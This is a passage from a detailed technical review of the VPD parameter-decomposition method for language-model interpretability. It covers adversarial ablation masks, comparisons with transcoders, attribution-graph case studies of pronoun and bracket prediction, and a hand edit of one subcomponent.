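When a decomposition marks most of its components as unimportant on some input, deleting them all and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test. The unrelated expert networks described earlier, a counterexample from Braun and colleagues, would pass it, because each input needs only its own expert and a last component makes the components add up to the original network's parameters.

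Suppose the target network is a single weight of 3 and its data contain ten tasks. Each task gets its own expert, also a weight of 3, so the last component must be -27 for the components to sum to 3. On an input from the first task, expert 1 alone gives the right output, so this decomposition passes the check, even though it describes a network that does only one thing as ten things plus a correction. Fading out the other components at the same rate doesn't expose the problem either, because the nine spare experts contribute 27 and the last component -27, which cancel at every strength. Removing components unequally does expose it. If we delete only the last component, the network multiplies its input by 30 instead of 3.

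Mechanistic faithfulness, as Bushnaq and colleagues call it, therefore requires the output to stay the same as the unneeded components are scaled down from 1 to 0, in any order and at any rates. The ten experts fail this test because the spare ones change the output whenever the last component no longer cancels them.

### Why random masks are a weak test

Nobody can try every combination, so SPD draws masks at random. This would easily reveal the flaw in the ten-expert example. With random masks on the nine spare experts and the last component, the network's weight would typically be off by about 8, when the right value is 3. Most of that error comes from a single large piece. Random masks are much worse at detecting a flaw that is spread over many small pieces.

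Suppose an input has 100 unimportant subcomponents, and fully removing them adds errors of +1 and -1 alternately. Here is what different tests find:

| Test | Net error |
|---|---|
| Remove all 100 | 0 |
| Halve all 100 | 0 |
| Random masks | typically 2.9 |
| Remove only the 50 that add +1 | 50 |

With random masks, the share removed from each subcomponent is uniform between 0 and 1. This share has a variance of 1/12, so the net error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/12}\approx2.9$. Fewer than one draw in a million would give an error above 15, so even a long training run is unlikely to produce one near 50. With $n$ subcomponents, the worst case is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical random error. In the VPD language model, where nearly 10,000 subcomponents are unused at each token position, that is about 170 times.

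A decomposition can have a low average loss under random masks and still be far from mechanistically faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues write that random masks were enough in many toy settings, but that they underestimated the importance of the worst case until they tried larger models.

### Searching for the worst masks

VPD keeps the random masks and adds an adversary, a second optimiser that looks for masks that do as much damage as possible. In SPD's formula for the masks, $m=g+(1-g)\,r$, the adversary can change only $r$, called the source, so it can't touch a subcomponent with an importance of 1. Its loss is

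$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\ D\big(f(x\mid W'(x,r)),\,f(x\mid W)\big).$$

The adversary searches by projected gradient ascent. At each update, it computes how each source affects the reconstruction loss, moves the sources in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. In the example with 100 subcomponents, if the net error is +1, the update lowers the sources of the subcomponents whose removal adds +1 and raises the others. Repeated updates reach the error of 50 that random draws would miss.

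A full search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD makes three updates per step and carries the sources over to the next batch, where they apply to new texts. Each of the 64 places in the batch has its own source for every subcomponent at each of 512 token positions, about 1.3 billion sources in all. The adversary's learning rate is 0.01, so a source typically needs about 30 training steps to move from one end of its range to the other. This makes it hard to fit the masks to any one text.

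Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but unprincipled, because the adversary could get stuck at a poor local maximum during training, making the loss look better than it is. For evaluation, they start with fresh sources, use more updates, and use the same sources for all texts in a batch.

The random masks are still useful because they stop training from stalling early on and keep VPD from neglecting average performance to improve the worst case. Like the random masks, the adversarial masks apply to a random subset of the 24 matrices at each position. This subset contains about half the matrices on average, and all 24 at only 4 percent of positions.

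### What the subcomponents leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues call the leftover in each matrix a Δ-component:

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top$$

The last component in the counterexample uses the same trick, but the trick is safe here because every Δ-component has a causal importance of zero, so the adversary can remove any fraction of that component.

Because the reconstruction losses aren't perfect and a Δ-component can have a high rank, VPD also penalises the Δ-component's size directly, through the mean squared value of its entries. Training starts with 400 steps that reduce only this penalty, followed by the main run of 400,000 steps. By the end, the mean square was $2.4\times10^{-6}$. Removing all the Δ-components while keeping every subcomponent whole raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so little of what the model does depends on the Δ-components.

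### Few subcomponents, each doing one thing

The complete loss, with the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used for the language model, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The exponent $p$ in the importance loss decreases linearly from 2 to 0.4 over training. At $p=2$, the penalty for an importance of 0.1 is only 0.01, so subcomponents can stay slightly active while VPD determines which ones are needed. At $p=0.4$, the penalty for the same importance is 0.40, which pushes small values to zero. The number of active subcomponents therefore starts high and falls during training.

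The frequency loss is the penalty mentioned earlier for subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such combining in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network that runs 64 rank-one circuits through layers of width 21. The circuits come in groups of eight that share their input or output neurons, so each group sums to a rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is in use at a time, so the importance loss gives VPD no reason to separate the circuits within a group.

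To favour the split, VPD adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c),$$

where $s_c$ is the sum of $|g|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over the $N$ token positions in a batch, roughly the number of positions that use it. If a group's eight circuits are equally common, separating them cuts each $s_c$ by a factor of eight and lowers the logarithm by about 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues also offer an argument for this form based on description length. Storing a subcomponent with $b$ bits of precision leaves an error of size proportional to $2^{-b}$, and that error does harm at each of the $s$ positions that use the subcomponent. If the harm grows with the $n$-th power of the error, keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

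$$b>\frac{1}{n}\log_2 s+\text{constant}.$$

With $n=2$, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit. Describing it takes that many bits at each position that uses it, so the total is proportional to $s\log_2 s$. The argument assumes that the same error is about equally harmful in every subcomponent, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

With the weights above, a subcomponent active at all 32,768 positions in a batch incurs a penalty of 8.5 units per use, compared with 1.5 for one active at a single position. VPD might therefore struggle with mechanisms that the model needs nearly everywhere. A reader raised a similar objection when Bushnaq and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. One of the researchers replied that VPD does find subcomponents active at almost every token, but would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of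 them at every position. Removing any of them would then do harm, so the masks couldn't help to tell them apart.

### With and without the adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but no adversarial loss to see what the adversary contributes. The version trained with the adversary predicted text much better when the sources were small, meaning the masks removed almost all of each part marked unimportant.

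This is consistent with how random masks average out. If nearly 10,000 unneeded subcomponents get independent masks, the average mask is almost always within 0.01 of 0.5. Training on random masks alone therefore never comes close to removing all of them at once, while an adversary can do so if that causes the most damage. But removing nearly everything at once is also the obvious check, and the expert networks pass it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the adversary improves the decomposition, but weaker evidence about how well the decomposition survives the worst combinations of masks.

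Bushnaq and colleagues measured that for the main decomposition by letting a fresh adversary make more and more updates on a batch of 128 texts:

| Updates by the adversary | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Under random masks the divergence was about 0.24, though this figure may not be strictly comparable because that test leaves some matrices unmasked. If the target model gave one token a probability of 100 percent, a divergence of 0.24 would mean that the masked model gave that token 79 percent, and 0.83 would mean 44 percent. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 updates the masked model is much worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary has changed only what the importance function allowed.

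Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to 20 updates and not at all to 160. They call their adversary relatively primitive and think training against a better one could produce much more robust decompositions. A better adversary would probably also find more damaging masks within the same 20 updates, so 0.83 is a lower bound on the possible damage.

The adversary also affected which subcomponents they counted as necessary when they traced the model's computation on particular prompts. They say this casts doubt on most other methods for finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour, which test the subnetwork with random removals or look for the largest set of parts that can be deleted together. The doubt seems fair, since those tests missed the error of 50 above. We won't know how many published subnetworks would fail until someone runs an adversary on them.

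### Adding up explanations

Bushnaq and colleagues want this robustness mainly so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. Keeping both sets should then work for both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_1\mid\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_2\mid\theta)$$

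Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output on $x_1$ to be preserved when we keep every component in $S_1$ or $S_2$ and delete the rest. Components in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ are unimportant on $x_1$, so the output must be preserved whether we keep or delete them. The ten experts show what can go wrong without this requirement. Expert 1 explains the first task and expert 2 explains the second, but together they multiply the input by 6 instead of 3.

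In principle, researchers could explain the model's behaviour on single texts, combine those explanations into an account of one general behaviour, such as closing brackets, and continue until they had covered the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness is needed.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that two sets of weights won't interfere with each other's outputs, which is less than the word "explanation" suggests. Someone still has to work out what the weights in the combined set do together, and that set grows with every input added.

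Adding up explanations also doesn't need the full worst case, because the combinations that matter are unions of the sets of subcomponents that the model uses on real inputs, and these are a tiny fraction of all possible masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar improvement to their adversary, which could concentrate on sums of the subcomponents that are important for other texts in the batch. The divergence under such masks would measure more directly than the figures in the table whether explanations add up.

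### Can the demand be too strict?

In theories of superposition, a network holds more circuits than neurons, and the circuits it isn't using still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or -0.01 to some value. With random signs, the total is typically about 1, which a later nonlinearity might filter out. If an adversary removes only the negative ones, the total is about 50. Even the right decomposition into these circuits would fail that test unless it marked thousands of idle circuits as important.

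Braun and colleagues had expected that removing any combination of parts from networks of this kind would cause an error no larger than about the noise in the target's outputs. That seems right for typical combinations, but the later example shows that it can't be true for the worst one.

VPD addresses this by sharing each mask across many texts. The signs of the noise differ from text to text, so a mask that removes the 5,000 circuits with negative noise on one text removes a random mixture of positive and negative noise on another, and typically changes the total there by only 0.7. A flaw like the -27 in the ten experts does the same damage on every input, so shared masks can still expose it. Sharing also matches how people would use a decomposition. If an engineer deletes the subcomponents that a model uses for biology, she wants the model to behave as before on all other texts, and her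 choice is very unlikely to line up with the noise in any of them.

The large divergences are hard to dismiss as harmless noise, because the adversary had to use the same sources for all 128 texts and still reached an average of 40. However, it could adjust about 10,000 live subcomponents, so it may have partly fitted its masks to those texts. Applying the masks to a new batch would settle this. If the divergence stayed high, the decomposition would have systematic flaws, and if it fell sharply, much of the damage would come from noise.

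Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They propose that a decomposition is good enough if the removals people actually make are unlikely to be among the harmful ones. On this view, circuits that seem idle do contribute slightly to the output, but leaving them out gives a mostly faithful and far shorter account. This standard is reasonable for edits that people choose by hand, but less reassuring for edits found by gradient descent, because an optimiser searching for a particular change in behaviour could find the same rare, harmful combinations that the adversary does.

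## What do the components of a trained language model do?

The results so far on the four-block language model cover how VPD trains and how well the decomposition survives ablation, but not what the subcomponents do. Bushnaq and colleagues trained this model themselves on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The model has 67 million parameters, and VPD decomposes about 28 million of them.

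The subcomponents still in use after training, meaning those with an average causal importance above one in a million, are spread unevenly over the four layers, which the paper numbers from 0:

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Active at an average token position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Layer 1 has fewer than half as many subcomponents as any other layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the layer's decomposition is somewhat pathological, partly because its MLP subcomponents interact with each other unusually often.

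### How well the decomposed model predicts text

The target model's loss on new text is 2.71, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the leftover Δ-components and measured the loss under several kinds of mask:

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of the target's training |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, no masks | 2.71 | 100% |
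| Every subcomponent kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep only importances above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep only importances above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep only importances above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the target was when it had the same loss. For example, the model that keeps only subcomponents with an importance above 0 predicts text about as well as the target did after 11.8 percent of its training. These percentages look worse than the losses because a model improves slowly late in training, so raising the loss by 0.01 lowers the percentage by 18 points.

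Random masks raise the loss less than removing everything marked unimportant, because on average they leave half of each unimportant subcomponent in place. The two losses would be the same if those subcomponents did nothing, so the difference of 0.10 suggests that many of them contribute a little.

Few other papers report the figure in the last column. Bushnaq and colleagues found one result to compare with VPD's. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10 percent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, while VPD recovered 8 to 27 percent with the whole model decomposed. They caution that the comparison assumes both target models made similarly efficient use of their training. GPT-4 is also vastly larger, so I would put little weight on the comparison.

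Most of the masked models generate text that seems similar to the target model's. Even after 20 updates by the adversary, the text isn't entirely nonsensical, which surprised the researchers.

### Fewer active parts than a transcoder?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, with an average of 8 to 64 active at a time. They then replaced all four MLP layers at once with the transcoders.

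Active parts are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer latent affects several layers, while describing one MLP with VPD takes subcomponents from two matrices. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix is also larger, with 3,840 numbers compared with about 1,536 for a per-layer latent. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per MLP output, and active parameters. By all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

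This first comparison wasn't like for like, because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas these transcoders learned to match each layer's activations. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million, and the comparison can't show whether the extra data mattered.

The researchers addressed the first problem by training the transcoders on the final output too. They then had to choose whether each transcoder would receive the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations containing errors from the earlier transcoders (error-propagating inputs). Transcoders that reproduced their MLPs exactly would do equally well with either.

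With clean inputs in both training and testing, the best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18. When the researchers tested transcoders trained this way with error-propagating inputs, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained on error-propagating inputs reached 0.32 in their own setting but 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings, and also when only one MLP was replaced at a time. (These figures are higher than the 0.23 for masking all 24 matrices in the table above, so the two evaluations may not be comparable.)

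VPD no longer has the best trade-off once the training objectives match, but it is much less sensitive to the test setting than the transcoders are. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. That seems right, but VPD's stability is weaker evidence in its favor, because its training masks random subsets of matrices and so covers cases similar to all three tests, while each transcoder was trained in only one setting. A fairer comparison would use a transcoder trained on a random mixture of settings.

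### Coherence, splitting and agreement between runs

Intruder detection was used to measure how interpretable the parts are. A language model is given several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. VPD scored much higher when causal importances below 0.1 were ignored. It then did about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

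Ignoring small importances is reasonable, since it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, and the transcoders also discard their weakest activations. But whether a transcoder latent is active depends on a vector at one position, while VPD's importance function takes the complete text as input, including later words. That function could make a subcomponent look coherent by marking it as important only in suitable contexts, even if its weights respond much more broadly. Scoring subcomponents by their own activations would show how much this matters.

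To test for feature splitting, the researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, which differs from the rule used for the 9,972 figure. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the clearest result in VPD's favour because both comparisons covered an eightfold range.

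They also checked whether one part in a small decomposition matched several in a large one, counting two parts as a match if their writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of latents had more than one match in the larger version. For VPD, the figure was 2.7 percent.

This second test looks less decisive in light of how much VPD's results vary between runs. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, found each part's closest counterpart in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities:

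| Parts compared | Trained to match | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions | Final output | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | Final output | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | Final output | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Each layer's activations | 0.61 |

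Before training, the similarity is 0.13 for VPD's directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the runs agree far more than chance would predict. But a typical VPD writing direction has no counterpart above 0.5 even in a run of the same size, so it is very unlikely to have two. The researchers report that the pattern holds for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

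VPD's results agree across seeds slightly more than those of transcoders trained on the final output, which is the like-for-like comparison, but much less than those of transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, a finding such as "this subcomponent detects verbs" would mean something different, because another run might divide the same weights differently.

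The team that developed VPD made all these measurements, and one of its members trained the transcoders. The team has released its code, so others can repeat the comparisons with their own baselines.

### How to draw an attribution graph

To follow a computation through several layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw an attribution graph for a single text. Each node is a subcomponent at one token position, and each arrow estimates how strongly one node affects another. For a source $c'$ and a target $c$, the attribution is

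$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's reading of the activations and $g$ is its causal importance. The derivative gives the target's sensitivity to the source. Multiplying by $a_{c'}$ turns this into an estimate of the source's total contribution, and multiplying by $g_{c'}$ removes sources that don't matter on this text.

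The star means the gradient can't pass through any other subcomponent. Suppose the source has a reading of 2, and increasing it by 1 raises the target by 0.5 directly and by another 0.3 through a third subcomponent. The ordinary derivative is 0.8, but the starred one is 0.5, so with an importance of 1 the attribution is 1. The effect through the third subcomponent appears as separate arrows. Because every layer adds its result to the residual stream, a direct arrow can skip layers.

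Even a short text involves hundreds of subcomponents, most of which have nothing to do with the prediction of interest. The researchers therefore prune the graph:

1. Choose one token to explain, such as "her" after "The princess lost".
2. Take the subcomponents that the importance function marks as active on this text, and use its values as starting points.
3. Keep the weights and subcomponents fixed, and adjust only the importances. The loss rewards a high probability for the chosen token under random and adversarial masks, and penalises every importance above zero.
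4. Draw the arrows between the subcomponents that are left.

With only one text, the adversary can't share its masks across a batch, so it could exploit noise in the thousands of inactive subcomponents. The researchers therefore let it set masks only for the subcomponents that were initially active on the text, and assign random masks to the rest.

They also made a second, much smaller graph for each prediction by using the importances themselves as masks, without random or adversarial ones. Comparing the two shows how much the choice of masks affects the explanation.

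### Why "her" follows "The princess lost"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph pruned with adversarial masks has 150 subcomponents. To interpret them, the researchers read examples of where each one is active and used short labels written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels sometimes missed part of a subcomponent's role.

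Two routes contribute most to "her". The first carries information about gender:

1. At "princess", subcomponents 327 and 3473 of the layer 0 MLP respond to the word. The second is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.
2. In layer 3, value subcomponent 676 picks up this signal at "princess". Query and key subcomponents that are active at almost every token make "lost" attend to the word before it.
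3. Output subcomponent 281 writes the result at "lost", which raises the probability of "her".

The second route starts from the verb:

1. At "lost", verb-related subcomponents of the layer 0 MLP respond, including 3063 and 1189.
2. They feed subcomponent 401 of the layer 2 MLP, which responds to words used as verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its readings are 12.7 and 19.1 on the two verbs but only 2.9 on the second "like".
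3. Subcomponent 773 of the same MLP then raises the probability of "her".

Removing subcomponent 281 from the full target model changed the top prediction from "her" to "his", which is some direct evidence for the first route.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown", where the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Of the 150 subcomponents in the first graph, 95 also appear at the same positions in this one. These include the verb route but not the subcomponents that carry femaleness. Their description of the verb route as favouring object pronouns can't be quite right if the route also helps to predict "his", which is never an object pronoun, so "possessive" may be a better label.

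The smaller graphs, pruned without random or adversarial masks, have six subcomponents each. For the princess sentence, these are 327, 3473, 676 and 281 from the first route, and 401 and 773 from the second. The gender route for the prince sentence uses different subcomponents, which are active in both male and female contexts but more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". This result and the effect of removing 281 suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman, but two sentences are not enough to establish a general rule.

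### Six subcomponents or 150?

The six-subcomponent graph looks like a complete explanation when tested with importance masks or random masks, but it fails against an adversary. It gives "her" a probability of 0.895 when the importances serve as masks and 0.969 under random masks, both higher than the target model's own 0.586. With the same six subcomponents, the model also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". Four updates by an adversary, however, bring the probability on the princess sentence below 0.0005. Pruning with random masks alone gave 14 subcomponents, and the probability collapsed under an adversary there too.

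Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" but don't suppress other computations that would predict something else. The larger graph includes many more of the subcomponents needed to suppress those computations. It is also incomplete, since the probability of "her" is 0.443 under adversarial masks.

The number 150 shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on the adversary and on the penalty for each active subcomponent, which the researchers set to 0.09 for the princess and 0.05 for the prince. A stronger adversary might show that more subcomponents are necessary. Because the loss rewards a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the target's 0.586, pruning can also discard subcomponents that make the target less certain. The VPD paper describes an alternative loss that compares the full list of probabilities, which would be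 better for explaining what the target itself does.

The researchers traced only the main routes and didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

### How the model closes a bracket

The second case study uses the text "< u , v >", a common notation in mathematics. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. It must have kept track of the bracket that opened three tokens earlier. The graph pruned with adversarial masks has 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. The main steps are:

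1. In layer 1, "v" attends to the opening bracket. The query subcomponent is active at almost every token. One of the two key subcomponents at the bracket is equally general, and the other responds to punctuation and formatting.
2. Eight value subcomponents pass on information from the bracket. Three of them (102, 249 and 788) respond mainly to angle brackets, more strongly to opening than to closing ones. Among the five output subcomponents at "v", 899 is active mainly while an angle bracket remains open.
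3. In layer 2, this information helps to activate two query subcomponents, 270 and 279, which look for an earlier opening mark. Key subcomponents 197 and 347 respond to opening brackets of several kinds. The second attention step thus builds on the first.
4. Nine value subcomponents and fourteen output subcomponents carry more specific information about the bracket to "v".
5. Subcomponent 1560 of the layer 2 MLP and 1414 of the layer 3 MLP turn this into a prediction of the closing angle bracket.

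This is also one of the few places where the researchers used VPD's grouping method. It grouped value subcomponent 102 in layer 1 with value subcomponents 121 and 484 in layer 2, all of which respond to opening angle brackets.

To test the account, they removed parts of it from the full target model:

| Removed from the target model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Either of the two MLP subcomponents in step 5 | 0.158 or 0.243 |
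| Both of them | 0.046 |
| The graph's layer 1 attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| The graph's layer 2 attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| The graph's layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model shifts towards other closing marks, so it still predicts that something must close but no longer which kind of bracket. Removing the layer 2 outputs has a similar effect, raising the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. Without the layer 1 outputs, the model's top prediction is that the text has ended, with a probability of 0.056. These results fit the proposed steps well, and they don't depend on how the graph was pruned because they come from the target model itself.

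Output subcomponent 806 is the exception in layer 3. Removing it ruins the prediction, but this is probably because it sets the typical size of the activations rather than because it has anything to do with brackets.

The choice of masks matters here too. When the researchers removed the layer 1 outputs from the pruned graph and used the importances as masks, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the full model. A graph pruned without random or adversarial masks has 14 subcomponents, and the route the researchers trace through it skips layer 1 attention, even though the target model relies on that attention.

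The model also ranks ">" first after "u", with a probability of 0.119, but not after the comma. Its query subcomponents don't depend on a preceding comma. The researchers therefore suggest that the longer text makes a mathematical context more likely, and that the model detects an unfinished expression after a comma.

Brackets may be an unusually favourable example. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised by how many of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents deal with closing marks, and suggest that this is one of relatively few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well. They also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories, and its subcomponents and graphs were cleaner.

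### What the arrows leave out

Nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone. An arrow shows how strongly one subcomponent affects another on one text, but not the rule that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call their explanations incomplete.

For example, suppose two subcomponents each add 1 to the input of a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)$. Together they produce an output of 0.5, but either one alone produces zero. The gradient at this point is 1 for both, so each gets an attribution of 1. The graph shows two equal contributions but doesn't show that the neuron needs both. Saturated attention can cause the opposite error by making an important source look irrelevant, as it did with APD's attributions.

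Some connections are simpler than this. Apart from a rescaling step, the inputs to the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix are linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs. The difficulty comes from the neurons and the softmax, where many contributions can combine nonlinearly.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a first estimate of how often this happens in the MLPs. For two subcomponents $c$ and $c'$ of the first MLP matrix, they measure

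$$I_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_i|u_{c,i}|\,|u_{c',i}|}{\sum_i u_{c,i}^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_t s_{c,t}\,s_{c',t}}{\sum_t s_{c,t}^2},\qquad s_{c,t}=|g_{c,t}\,a_{c,t}|.$$

The first factor is large if both subcomponents write strongly to the same neurons $i$. The second is large if both are important and have strong readings at the same token positions $t$. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1.

In layer 0, most interaction scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large scores were between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. Layer 1 had particularly many interactions. The researchers expect unrelated circuits not to interact, since they would otherwise disturb each other's results. The measurements give this some support, but the score is crude because it shows where two subcomponents could interact without showing whether the interaction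 changes the output.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent performs a single job, changing its weights should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)" by trying to make the model follow the eyes with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Always putting "o" after a colon wouldn't work, because colons mostly have other uses.

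They found six subcomponents in the second matrix of the layer 2 MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere, even to the same character in other contexts. They edited one of them, number 2359. They left its reading direction $v$ alone and replaced its writing direction $u$ with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o":

$$W'=W-\left(u+\alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|}\right)v^\top$$

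Here $e_o$ is the vector for "o" in the matrix that converts activations into token scores, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's readings are negative on emoticons. A reading of -10 with $\alpha=3$ adds 30 units in the direction of "o".

The edit worked as intended and required no training beyond the decomposition. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edited model predicts all emoticons as shocked faces. The VPD paper measured success more narrowly, as the average probability of "o" on tokens where subcomponent 2359 is active. This measure excludes emoticons that activate only the other five subcomponents.

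The researchers measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. They measured it separately for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and for tokens throughout the dataset where the subcomponent was unimportant. Some side effects are likely because the edit applies to every token. If the subcomponent has a reading of -0.5 on an ordinary colon, the same edit adds 1.5 units towards "o". Layer 3 also processes the new signal before it reaches the output.

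For comparison, LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix, were trained to predict "o" while changing other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, they did better on both measures.

The researchers used subcomponent 2359 to find the adapters' training examples, so the adapters benefited somewhat from VPD. The hand edit had an advantage too, because the researchers deliberately chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They call the example cherry-picked and the investigation very preliminary, but they think such edits could be useful where labelled examples are hard to obtain or where people need to understand the change. The edit shows that a subcomponent's reading direction can pick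 out a narrow context well enough to control the model there, although ordinary training worked better when it had enough examples.

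## How is attention divided up when one behaviour uses several heads?

Attention heads often don't match a layer's behaviours one to one, although they are the obvious units to divide the layer into because each has its own queries, keys and values. Several heads may share one behaviour, so that removing any one of them only weakens it, and one head may take part in several behaviours. In layer 1 of the language model decomposed with VPD, the head that attends most to the previous token puts only about 60 percent of its attention there, and four of the other five heads seem to contribute to previous-token attention too.

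Many researchers still study heads one at a time, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced an interactive tool for doing so. Transcoders aren't a ready alternative, because they were designed for MLP layers, which don't combine information from different positions. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which give each latent its own attention pattern by mixing the patterns of the layer's heads. A latent can then draw on several heads, but the method doesn't explain the heads' patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interactions between features. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this approach doesn't find units that can span several heads. They think VPD may be the first method to satisfactorily decompose computations that do.

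### The attention score as a sum over pairs

Take a single head $h$, with a query at position $t$ and a key at an earlier position $t'$. If $\tau=t-t'$ is the distance between them and $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that distance, the score is, up to a constant,

$$s^h_{t,t'}=(W_Q^h\,a_t)^\top R_\tau\,(W_K^h\,a_{t'}).$$

VPD writes both matrices as sums of subcomponents:

$$W_Q^h=\sum_c u_c^h\,v_c^\top,\qquad W_K^h=\sum_{c'}u_{c'}^h\,v_{c'}^\top.$$

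Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. Putting the sums into the first formula and multiplying out gives

$$s^h_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot a_t)\,\big((u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\,u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot a_{t'}).$$

This is the formula from the discussion of rotary encodings, without the masks. Each term belongs to one pair of subcomponents and is the product of three numbers: the query subcomponent's reading, the key subcomponent's reading, and a coupling that measures how well their writing directions match in this head at this distance.

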